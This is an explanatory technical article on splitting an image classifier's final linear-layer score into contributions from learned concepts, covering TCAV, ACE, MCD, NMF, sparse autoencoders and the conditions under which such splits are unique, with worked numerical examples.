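# Splitting a linear classifier's decisions into contributions from learned concepts

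## The final linear layer and the idea of a concept

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as zebra, police van or living room. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long series of simple numerical operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. The last step is very often a linear layer. For each class, this layer multiplies a list of numbers describing the picture by a list of weights and adds up the products to get a score. The sum has one term for each number in the description. Concept decomposition regroups it so that each term is the part of the score that came from one concept, a pattern in those numbers that may correspond to something like stripes, wheels or grass.

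### From a picture to a class score

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, write a classifier as f = g∘h, where g works on the output of h. The feature extractor, h, contains nearly all of the network. It turns the picture into a coarse grid, with a vector φ_xy of F numbers at each position (x, y). Each number is the activation of one neuron (many papers say unit or channel) at that position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used a version of the GoogLeNet network with a 14 × 14 grid and 1,024 neurons, so the last stage received each photograph as 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers.

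The second part is the head, and it does very little. It averages the vectors over all positions, a step that goes by the name of global average pooling, and so obtains a single feature vector φ. (From here on, "feature vector" without further detail means this pooled one.) Every class has its own class weight vector w, also F numbers long, and a single extra number, the bias b. The class score, or logit, is

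φ·w + b = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_F w_F + b.

A final function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total over all classes.

To illustrate all the steps with a toy case, suppose a network has two neurons, a 2 × 2 grid and two classes, zebra and horse. For one photograph, the vectors at the four grid positions are (4, 0), (2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and their average is φ = (2, 1). The zebra weights are (1.5, 0.5) with a bias of −0.5, and the horse weights are (0.5, 1) with no bias.

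| Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Horse | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Adding 10 to both logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a high logit does not by itself mean a confident prediction. Concept decompositions still divide the logit rather than the probability, because softmax does not preserve the sum of contributions. Its exponentials turn added terms into multiplied ones, and its output also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

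This structure is common. Vielhaben and colleagues list as examples ResNets and Inception networks, two standard families of image classifier, and Swin transformers, a newer design that also averages over positions. Some other transformers classify from one dedicated summary vector. Their last layer is still linear, but it doesn't work on an average over the grid, so the score can't be traced back to places in the picture.

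### Attribution and additivity

Attribution means dividing a model's output among its inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as a list of numbers, one for each input's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. A common requirement is additivity, which means that the contributions plus a fixed starting value sum to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and treat it as a sanity check on the attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it local accuracy.

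It is hard to say how a whole deep network's score should be divided among its input pixels. One natural idea is to multiply each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this fails for the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Many methods try to fix this, but they disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, which users should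 report along with the result.

Much of the trouble disappears at the final layer, where the score is already a sum. In the toy case, three rules all give neuron 1 a contribution of 3 to the zebra logit. Insertion switches the neuron on while neuron 2 is at zero, which raises the logit from −0.5 to 2.5. Occlusion switches it off in the full feature vector, which lowers the logit from 3 to 0. Gradient-times-input multiplies the neuron's value by the gradient, which here is just the weight, giving 2 × 1.5. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for concepts. If everything between the concepts and the score is linear apart from a constant, the three rules give identical contributions, and these add up exactly to the score that the concepts reproduce.

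The contributions depend, though, on how we divide the vector into parts. The vector (2, 1) is 2 units of neuron 1 plus 1 unit of neuron 2, but it is also (1, 1) + (1, 0). The first division splits the zebra score before the bias into 3 and 0.5, and the second splits it into 2 and 1.5. Both pairs sum to 3.5, so additivity alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why not stop at neurons

The sum already has one term per neuron. These terms are exact and need no extra computation, but they are hard to read. The GoogLeNet variant above would give 1,024 of them for each class, and a term means little to someone who does not know what its neuron responds to. A neuron may also contribute to several distinct concepts at once, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) discuss as superposition in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Conversely,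 one recognisable pattern may be spread thinly over many neurons.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, asked crowd workers to compare two explanations of the same prediction by the same network, one built from individual neurons and one from concept directions. For the neuron baseline, they ranked neurons by their terms in the class score and named each one with Network Dissection, which matches a neuron's activations against a dictionary of annotated visual concepts. For every architecture in the study, the workers on average found the concept explanations more reasonable. This is evidence about what people find sensible, but both explanations split the same score, and the workers could not tell which split was closer to the network's own computation.

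In these methods, a concept is a direction in feature space (the space of all possible feature vectors), or a linear subspace spanned by several directions, found from data or annotations. It need not match any human category. The hope that it often will rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) states as the observation that deep networks learn to represent meaningful concepts as directions. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

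### One prediction or the whole model

In the toy case, neuron 1 contributes 3 to the zebra score, which is its weight, 1.5, multiplied by its activation, 2. The weight is the same for every photograph, but the activation depends on the photograph. An explanation of a single prediction is local. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) uses "global" only for an explanation of an entire model, a class or a set of examples.

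A global explanation is hard to derive from many local ones. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with importance maps of two cat pictures, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how much ears matter to the class "cat", a person would have to go through the pictures one at a time and form an impression. Vielhaben and colleagues object that this invites confirmation bias, and that the features a person assembles this way may not be the ones the model has. A concept is the same direction in every picture, so its contributions can at least be compared across pictures.

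### From heatmaps to concepts

The first widely used explanations of image classifiers were heatmaps over pixels, or saliency maps. The class activation maps that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, which use the linear head directly, are an example. A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence is but not what it is, so a bright patch on a dog's head could be about the ears, the fur or the colour. Fel and colleagues describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that pixel weights are at the wrong level of abstraction for human reasoning.

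Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written in each, varying how often the caption matched the picture. Testing the networks on pictures without captions gave an approximate ground truth, since a network that relied on the captions would do badly. Fifty crowd workers then looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

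The same paper proposed an alternative, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To test for stripes, a user collects a few dozen striped pictures and a set of random ones, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's vector, v. For each picture of a class, TCAV computes the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class logit changes as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive derivative. Because any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

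In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores followed the ground truth closely. However, the crowd workers saw only saliency maps, so the result is stronger evidence against the maps than for TCAV as an aid to people. On two widely used networks, TCAV linked stripes to zebras, red to fire engines, and a "female" concept to the class "apron".

Two limits of TCAV shaped later work. It can only test concepts that someone thinks to propose, and its score counts only the signs of derivatives, so it does not measure how much of a logit a concept accounts for. At a final linear layer, the gradient of the logit is w for every picture, so the derivative is always v·w and the score can only be 0 or 1.

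Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to find concepts without relying on a person to think of them. ACE cuts about 50 pictures of a class into coarse, medium and fine segments. It passes the segments through the network, clusters those with similar activations, discards outliers and ranks the remaining clusters by TCAV score. People found the clusters coherent. When asked to pick the odd image out of six, about 30 participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. Vielhaben and colleagues criticise the segmentation because it takes no account of the model, and because the resized and padded segments are unlike any picture the network was trained on.

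Splitting the class score itself removes the other limit. In the 2018 paper, Zhou and colleagues express the class weight vector as a weighted sum of concept directions learned from annotated images, which makes the logit a sum of named contributions and a residual that no concept covers. For one picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" accounted for 21% of the score, "palm" for 8%, "tail" for 7% and the residual for 46%. MCD, the 2023 method, instead splits the feature vector, using concepts that are subspaces it finds without labels. In its worked example, a police van, the concepts' example pictures suggest livery, blue lights and tyres. These concepts all raised the logit, and only the residual, which covered mostly background, lowered it.

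Later work also writes the logit as a sum of concept contributions. In *FaCT* (2025), the weights in this sum depend on the input. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose concept names first and then fit directions to them, because discovered concepts are otherwise just "factor 1" and "factor 2" until somebody labels them.

### What a decomposition is for

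People use these methods mainly to find out whether a classifier is right for a good reason, and what caused the error when it is wrong. A network can score well by relying on the background, or on anything else that tends to appear with the object in the training pictures. For example, ACE found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. When Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images, 48 had a jersey in them. A decomposition shows how much each concept contributed to the decision on a single picture. Zhou and colleagues show two networks that both correctly label a scene as a crosswalk, one of them with an airplane concept among its top contributions. They also show a card table in a recreation room that both networks get wrong. One labels it "art school", with contributions from hand, paper and drawing, and the other "cafeteria",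 with contributions from table, chair and map. A heatmap might not have shown this difference, because it could have highlighted the same part of the table in both cases.

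## What counts as a concept and how concepts are found

Measuring how much a concept added to a score requires first deciding which part of feature space the concept occupies. Vielhaben and colleagues give four definitions, from strict to loose. Under the strictest, a concept is a single neuron. The second allows any set of orthogonal directions, which amounts to rotating the neuron axes. The third drops the orthogonality requirement, so concepts can be arbitrary directions. Under the loosest, a concept is a subspace of several dimensions, such as a plane, at any angle to the others.

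Suppose a network has three neurons, and a picture gives the feature vector φ = (11, 4, 2). The table shows how each definition splits this vector.

| Definition | Concepts | Split of φ |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | the three axes | 11, 4 and 2 units |
| Orthogonal directions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 9.8 and 6.4 units, residual (0, 0, 2) |
| Arbitrary directions | c1 = (1, 0, 0) and c2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 8 and 5 units, residual (0, 0, 2) |
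| Subspaces | the plane of the first two axes | (11, 4, 0), residual (0, 0, 2) |

All four splits add up to φ. Two of them include the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), but the same picture has 9.8 units of it in one split and 5 in the other, because the amount of a concept in a picture depends on the other concepts in the set.

### Single neurons

Using individual neurons as concepts requires no search, and there is some reason to think that their axes are easier to interpret than random directions. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, cite experiments by Bau and colleagues in which randomly rotating the feature space gave directions that were harder to interpret.

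The usual objection to treating single neurons as concepts is superposition, the mixing of several concepts in one neuron. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 481 people and two standard image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine contrasting ones, and then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. Other participants did the same for directions extracted with non-negative matrix factorisation. People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the directions, and the gap was larger in deeper layers, where concept decompositions operate. The comparison may favour the directions a little, because the neurons were a broad sample while each direction was the dominant one of ten. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural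 Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also finds neurons worse than principal components for AlexNet, an older classifier.

The case for treating neurons as concepts revived in 2026, mostly through work on language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, the most popular alternative. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent jumble in what a neuron detects to the neuron expanding to related patterns during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and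 then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92% of activations among the neurons it tested in another language model, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. The study acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, a list that is hard to read through even if each neuron's meaning is clear.

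*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

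These figures describe neurons inside language models, so they don't measure how readable the pooled neurons that feed into an image classifier's final layer are. Cammarata reports one result for an image classifier, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Neurons may therefore be a good choice for classifiers built this way. But most people want to explain a network they already have, and for standard networks the trials by Colin and colleagues are more relevant evidence.

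### Orthogonal directions, arbitrary directions and subspaces

Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that the directions of independent concepts should be at right angles, so that the presence of one concept doesn't affect the score for the other. For example, "car" and "red" are independent because a car can be any colour. If their directions were less than 90° apart, a feature vector with a lot of "car" in it would also score on "red", and some cars would count as red whatever their colour. If the directions were more than 90° apart, some cars would count as not red even if they were red.

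The directions in a large set of concepts cannot all be much more than 90° apart, even for concepts that exclude each other, such as car and tree, where wider angles might be expected. Doumanoglou and colleagues searched numerically for the most spread-out arrangements and found that sets of more than 64 directions came out nearly orthogonal. The squared length of a sum of n unit vectors cannot be negative, so the average dot product between two of them is at least −1/(n − 1). For 65 vectors this is −1/64, or an angle of 90.9°.

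Doumanoglou and colleagues look for a rotation of the feature space in which only a few directions respond at any one position in an image. On the last layer of several networks, the rotated axes matched annotated concepts better than the neurons did. But the argument for orthogonal directions does not cover concepts that tend to occur together. A patch that shows a car door also shows part of a car, and they acknowledge that an orthogonal set cannot express this.

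Concepts can be arbitrary directions, such as the concept vectors of TCAV and ACE, and these need not be orthogonal. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't force concepts to be orthogonal, and that related concepts, such as the parts of an animal, may well not be. Concepts that are linearly independent but not at right angles are called oblique. In the three-neuron example, c1 and c2 are oblique, with an angle of 53° between them.

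A single direction can only represent how much of one fixed pattern is present. But wheels differ in size, viewing angle and hubcaps, so their feature vectors may spread over several dimensions. This is one reason to allow subspaces, and Vielhaben and colleagues give two more. A subspace can capture any linear structure, and a linear final layer cannot separate anything more complicated. A few subspaces can also replace a long list of single directions, each of which holds only a fragment of a concept.

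I would not count generality as evidence, though, and neither, in effect, do they.

The whole feature space is also a subspace, and treating it as a single concept would account for every score without explaining any of them. Vielhaben and colleagues recognise this trivial solution and support their preference for subspaces with tests that remove concepts from pictures.

### Extraction as dictionary learning

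Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the common methods for finding concept directions all solve one problem under different restrictions. Stack the feature vectors of n pictures as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each of the F neurons. Then look for a matrix V, whose k columns are the concept directions, and a matrix U, whose entries give the amount of each concept in each picture, such that

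A ≈ UVᵀ.

For picture i, φ_i ≈ u_i1 v_1 + … + u_ik v_k. V is the dictionary and the rows of U are the codes. The methods minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UVᵀ.

Without further restrictions, this problem has no unique solution. For any invertible k × k matrix M, replacing U with UM and V with V(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, so both dictionaries fit the data equally well. The restrictions therefore determine which concepts are found.

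| Method | Restriction | What a feature vector becomes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | the centre of one cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles | a mixture with positive and negative amounts |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and V contain no negative numbers | a sum of concepts, with nothing subtracted |
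| Sparse autoencoder | a neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero amounts per vector | a mixture of a few concepts from a dictionary that can be very large |

Suppose that neuron 1 responds to wheels and neuron 2 to grass, and that a picture with both has the feature vector (3, 1). NMF could describe it as 3 units of wheel plus 1 of grass. PCA might find the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), ignoring their lengths, and describe the same vector as 2 units of "wheel and grass" plus 1 unit of "wheel without grass", which is equally exact but harder to interpret. k-means would probably assign the picture to a wheel cluster and leave out the grass.

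PCA has two other weaknesses, according to Fel and colleagues. It finds directions in which the data vary, so it can miss a concept that is present to the same degree in every picture, such as the head in pictures of dogs. Its reconstructions of feature vectors can also contain negative entries, which cannot occur after a ReLU.

One study compared PCA, k-means and NMF, but not autoencoders, on the last layer of three image classifiers. It used 16,000 pictures from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To measure stability, the researchers extracted concepts from different subsets of the pictures, paired the most similar ones and measured how much the concepts in each pair differed. Lower values are better for both error and instability.

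| Measure | Network | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Relative reconstruction error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Relative reconstruction error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
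| Share of zeros in the codes | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

PCA reconstructed best, as expected, because the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees that no other set of k directions can do better. NMF came within 0.03 of it on every network and was more than twice as stable. Repeating PCA on new pictures of the same class may therefore give different concepts, and so a different explanation. However, stability only means that a result is repeatable. k-means was the most stable method, but it cannot describe a picture that contains two concepts. All three methods left a large reconstruction error, which limits how much of a class score their concepts can account for.

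Fel and colleagues regard NMF as the best compromise. Colin and colleagues also chose NMF over sparse autoencoders, because an autoencoder's results are sensitive to the training settings and it can learn directions with negative entries, which no activation after a ReLU can have.

### How MCD finds its subspaces

MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, assumes that the feature vectors of one concept lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. It finds these subspaces with sparse subspace clustering, which groups vectors that can be written as linear combinations of one another. Clustering by distance is poorly suited to this task. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are far apart but lie on the same line through the origin, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are closer together but lie on different lines. MCD's procedure has six steps.

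1. Collect feature vectors. The user chooses a set of pictures, either from one class or from the whole training set. Each picture gives one vector per grid position, and MCD takes a random sample of these vectors.
2. Express each vector by a few others. For each φ_i, MCD looks for coefficients r_ij such that φ_i ≈ Σ r_ij φ_j, where the sum leaves out φ_i itself and most coefficients are zero. A vector in a plane needs only two others from that plane, whereas a combination of vectors from elsewhere usually needs more. The non-zero coefficients therefore tend to point to vectors from the same subspace. A setting called γ balances sparsity against robustness to noise. Vielhaben and colleagues set it to 10 and found that values from 5 to 50 gave similar results.
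3. Remove outliers. A vector that needs large coefficients fits none of the subspaces well. MCD sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile of the summed absolute coefficients and then repeats step 2 for the remaining vectors.
4. Cluster spectrally. MCD treats |r_ij| + |r_ji| as the strength of the link between vectors i and j, and divides the resulting network where the links are weak. It does this with the eigenvectors of a matrix called the Laplacian. If there were no links at all between groups, this matrix would have exactly one zero eigenvalue per group, so a large gap after the first few small eigenvalues suggests how many concepts there are. The user can also fix the number in advance.
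5. Take the principal components of each cluster. These form a basis for the concept, so that MCD can look for it in new pictures.
6. Set the dimension. A rule that Fukunaga and Olsen published in 1971 estimates how many of the components to keep, by counting those whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest.

The basis vectors within a concept are at right angles, but different concepts can meet at other angles. On ten ImageNet classes and a version of ResNet50 with 2,048 neurons in its last layer, the concepts found by sparse subspace clustering had 44.2 dimensions on average. When Vielhaben and colleagues used k-means instead, the average rose to 74.7, and the concepts' example pictures looked broad and hard to tell apart. The concepts also lay closer together. The typical angle between two concepts, averaged over all the dimensions in which they can be compared, was 48° with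 k-means and 68° with sparse subspace clustering.

Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately left out any preference for concepts that people would recognise, because they think it could make a model look more interpretable than it is. The result still depends on the user's choices, most of all the choice of pictures and the number of clusters.

### When a feature vector splits in only one way

Once MCD has its subspaces, it writes each feature vector as a sum of one part in each concept subspace and a residual orthogonal to all of them. Vielhaben and colleagues state that this split is unique, assuming that the subspaces are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two share only the zero vector.

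That assumption is too weak. Add a third direction, c3 = (0, 1, 0), to c1 and c2 from the three-neuron example. Any two of these lines meet only at the origin, so they are pairwise disjoint. But all three lie in one plane, and c2 = 0.6 c1 + 0.8 c3. It is therefore possible to exchange c2 for a mixture of the other two without changing the total:

φ = 8 c1 + 5 c2 + 0 c3 + (0, 0, 2)

φ = 11 c1 + 0 c2 + 4 c3 + (0, 0, 2)

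There are infinitely many other splits. If the class weight vector is w = (1, 1, −1), the concepts contribute 8, 7 and 0 to the logit in the first split and 11, 0 and 4 in the second. The residual contributes −2 in both. Additivity holds for both splits, since each adds up to 13 before the bias, but the second concept accounts for more than half of that total in the first split and none of it in the second.

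The split is unique exactly when the concepts are jointly linearly independent, which means that no non-zero vector in one concept is a sum of vectors from the others. Any two splits of the same φ have the same residual, because φ has only one component at right angles to all the concepts. The differences between their concept parts therefore sum to zero, and if the concepts are independent, every difference must be zero. If the concepts are not independent, there are vectors, one from each concept and not all zero, that sum to zero. Adding each of these to the matching part of a split gives a different split of the same φ. Independence can be checked by placing the basis vectors of all the concepts side by side in a matrix. The concepts are independent exactly when the rank of this matrix equals its number of columns.

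Checking pairs is enough when concepts are orthogonal, because mutually orthogonal subspaces are always jointly independent. Oblique concepts, which MCD normally produces, can be pairwise independent without being jointly independent. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest removing any overlap between two subspaces and treating it as a separate concept. This does not help with the three lines, which have no overlap to remove.

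The problem probably did not arise in their main experiments. They used an average of 4.8 concepts per class with 44.2 dimensions each, which take up about 212 of the 2,048 dimensions. Subspaces in general position are independent as long as their dimensions add up to no more than the dimension of the whole space. The limit is lower for the Swin transformer they also studied, which has 768 neurons in its last layer, enough for at most 17 independent concepts of 44 dimensions.

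Even a unique split can be unstable. Suppose the second direction were (0.995, 0.1, 0), less than 6° from c1. The feature vector (11, 4, 2) would then consist of −28.8 units of c1, 40 units of the second concept and the same residual. A small change in either concept's direction, which a new sample of pictures might cause, would change both amounts a great deal.

### Dictionaries with more concepts than dimensions

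A space with F dimensions has at most F independent directions, so a dictionary with more than F concepts can never meet the condition. Fel and colleagues note that researchers usually end up with more concepts than neurons when they extract concepts class by class and then combine them. For example, 20 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make 20,000 concepts in ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions. The combined dictionary doesn't give unique splits, even if each class's own dictionary does.

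Sparse autoencoders usually have more concepts than dimensions by design. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, a dictionary needs more directions than dimensions to include them all. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. Its dictionary has 32,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, with 8 active for each token. Most tokens correspond to a small patch of the image. If any number of concepts could be active, in positive or negative amounts, the alternative codes for a single token would form a space of at least 31,232 dimensions.

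Sparsity can make the code unique again. If two codes, each with at most K active concepts, give the same vector, their difference is a combination of at most 2K concepts that sums to zero. Only one such code can therefore exist if every set of 2K concepts is linearly independent. For K = 8, this means every set of 16. It is enough for the directions to be nearly orthogonal, with all dot products between unit vectors smaller than 1/15 in size. The DINOv2 dictionary doesn't meet this stricter requirement, since it contains groups of similar directions and pairs that point in almost opposite directions. Its codes are also only approximate, with an R² just above 88% (100% would be perfect reconstruction). Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, report an R² of about 54% for a dictionary shared by three vision models,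 and about 60% when each model also has a private dictionary.

Fel, Wang and colleagues note that ordinary sparse autoencoders also learn a different dictionary of concepts each time they are trained. They make the dictionary more repeatable by requiring every concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations, but an activation can still be coded in more than one way. When a dictionary has more concepts than dimensions, the contributions still add up to the score of the reconstructed vector, but each concept's share depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier.

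## The contribution of a concept to one prediction

If the concepts are linearly independent, a feature vector splits into concept parts in only one way, and the dot product of each part with the class weight vector is that concept's contribution. Another method splits the weight vector instead and leaves the feature vector whole. The contributions sum exactly to the logit in both methods, but the two can rank the same pair of concepts in opposite orders for the same picture.

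### Multiplying each part by the weights

Vielhaben and colleagues write the pooled feature vector as a sum of one part per concept and a residual:

φ = φ^1 + φ^2 + … + φ^n + φ^⊥

Here φ^l lies in concept l, and φ^⊥ is at right angles to all the concepts. Multiplying both sides by w gives

φ·w = φ^1·w + φ^2·w + … + φ^n·w + φ^⊥·w.

The local concept relevance of concept l is its term in this sum, r^l = φ^l·w. For every picture, the relevances of all the concepts add up to exactly the logit minus the bias, without retraining or approximating the network.

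In the three-neuron example, the feature vector is φ = (11, 4, 2) and the class weight vector is w = (1, 1, −1). The concepts are c1 = (1, 0, 0) and c2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Part | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | (8, 0, 0) | 8 |
| c2 | (3, 4, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 2) | −2 |
| Total | (11, 4, 2) | 13 |

Finding the parts starts with the dot products of φ with the two directions, which are 11 and 9.8. These overstate the amounts, because c1 and c2 overlap (their dot product is 0.6) and each dot product with φ includes some of the other concept. If the picture contains a units of c1 and b units of c2, then a + 0.6b = 11 and 0.6a + b = 9.8, so a = 8 and b = 5. With more concepts, all their basis vectors form the columns of a matrix C, and ordinary least squares gives the vector of coefficients a by solving CᵀCa = Cᵀφ. A concept with several dimensions has several coefficients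 in a, and its part φ^l is the sum of its basis vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.

Neither the basis chosen within a concept nor the length of a direction affects r^l. If c1 were twice as long, the picture would contain 4 units of it instead of 8, and each unit would add 2 to the logit instead of 1.

A concept can be strongly present and still contribute little, because its part of the activation may be nearly at right angles to w. In Fel and colleagues' example, the grass in a picture of a St Bernard may matter a great deal for describing the activations but hardly at all for recognising the dog. Each class has its own weight vector, so the same part can raise one logit and lower another. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) reports a concept's effects on the predicted class and a rival class separately.

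### Concept scores and concept weights

When every concept is a single direction, φ^l is an amount u_l multiplied by the direction c_l, and the contribution becomes a product of two numbers:

r^l = u_l × (c_l·w)

This version is older than MCD. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues introduced it in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), as part of a method called ICE. They call the first factor the concept's score and the second its weight. As with a single neuron, only the score depends on the picture. In the example, the scores are 8 and 5, and the weights are 1 and 1.4.

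The weight is the same for every picture only because the rest of the network consists of averaging and a linear layer. At earlier layers, the effect of slightly increasing a concept varies between pictures, so ICE has to average it over a sample. Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer for this reason.

ICE normally finds its concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which does not allow negative scores. This can change the contributions. Suppose a second picture has the feature vector (2, 4, 2) and a logit of 4 before the bias. The unrestricted split is −1 unit of c1 and 5 units of c2, which contribute −1 and 7, and the residual contributes −2. The best fit without negative scores is 0 units of c1 and 4.4 of c2, which contribute 0 and 6.16, and the residual contributes −2.16. The total is still 4, but the evidence against the class that came from c1 now shows up only as lower contributions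 from c2 and the residual.

Kůr and colleagues show that ICE's contributions and the bias sum exactly to the logit of the reconstructed feature vector. The sum equals the network's own logit only when it includes the residual term.

### Splitting the class weights instead

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (Zhou et al., 2018) divides w but not φ. It needs a dictionary of named concept vectors, which come from Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled objects and their parts. Discarding concepts with fewer than 10 pictures left 660 concepts and about 30,000 pictures.

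For each concept, they trained a logistic classifier to predict whether the concept is present at a grid position from the feature vector there. The training labels came from the outlines, reduced to the size of the grid. Most positions do not show any given concept, so training used a fixed ratio of 1 positive example to 20 negatives. In five further rounds, they added negatives that were hard to classify. On held-out pictures, the mean average precision (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.63 with AlexNet's features to 0.80 with ResNet50's. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length 1, become the concept vector q_c.

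The method then approximates the class weight vector by a sum of a few concept vectors,

w = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + … + s_n q_n + r,

where r is the residual. It builds the sum greedily. At each step, it tries every concept in the dictionary, refits all the coefficients by least squares under the condition that none is negative, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual. Zhou and colleagues ruled out negative coefficients because they consider the absence of a concept harder to understand than its presence. Multiplying by φ gives the contributions:

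φ·w = s_1 (q_1·φ) + s_2 (q_2·φ) + … + s_n (q_n·φ) + r·φ

For one picture of a living room, "wall" accounted for 24.8% of the score, "sofa" for 9.3%, "table" for 6.25% and the residual for 40.2%. The coefficients s_c are fixed for each class, so only the readings q_c·φ differ between pictures of living rooms. A concept can still lower the score if its reading is negative. For networks with several layers after the grid, the method replaces w with an averaged gradient, and each picture then gets its own set of concepts.

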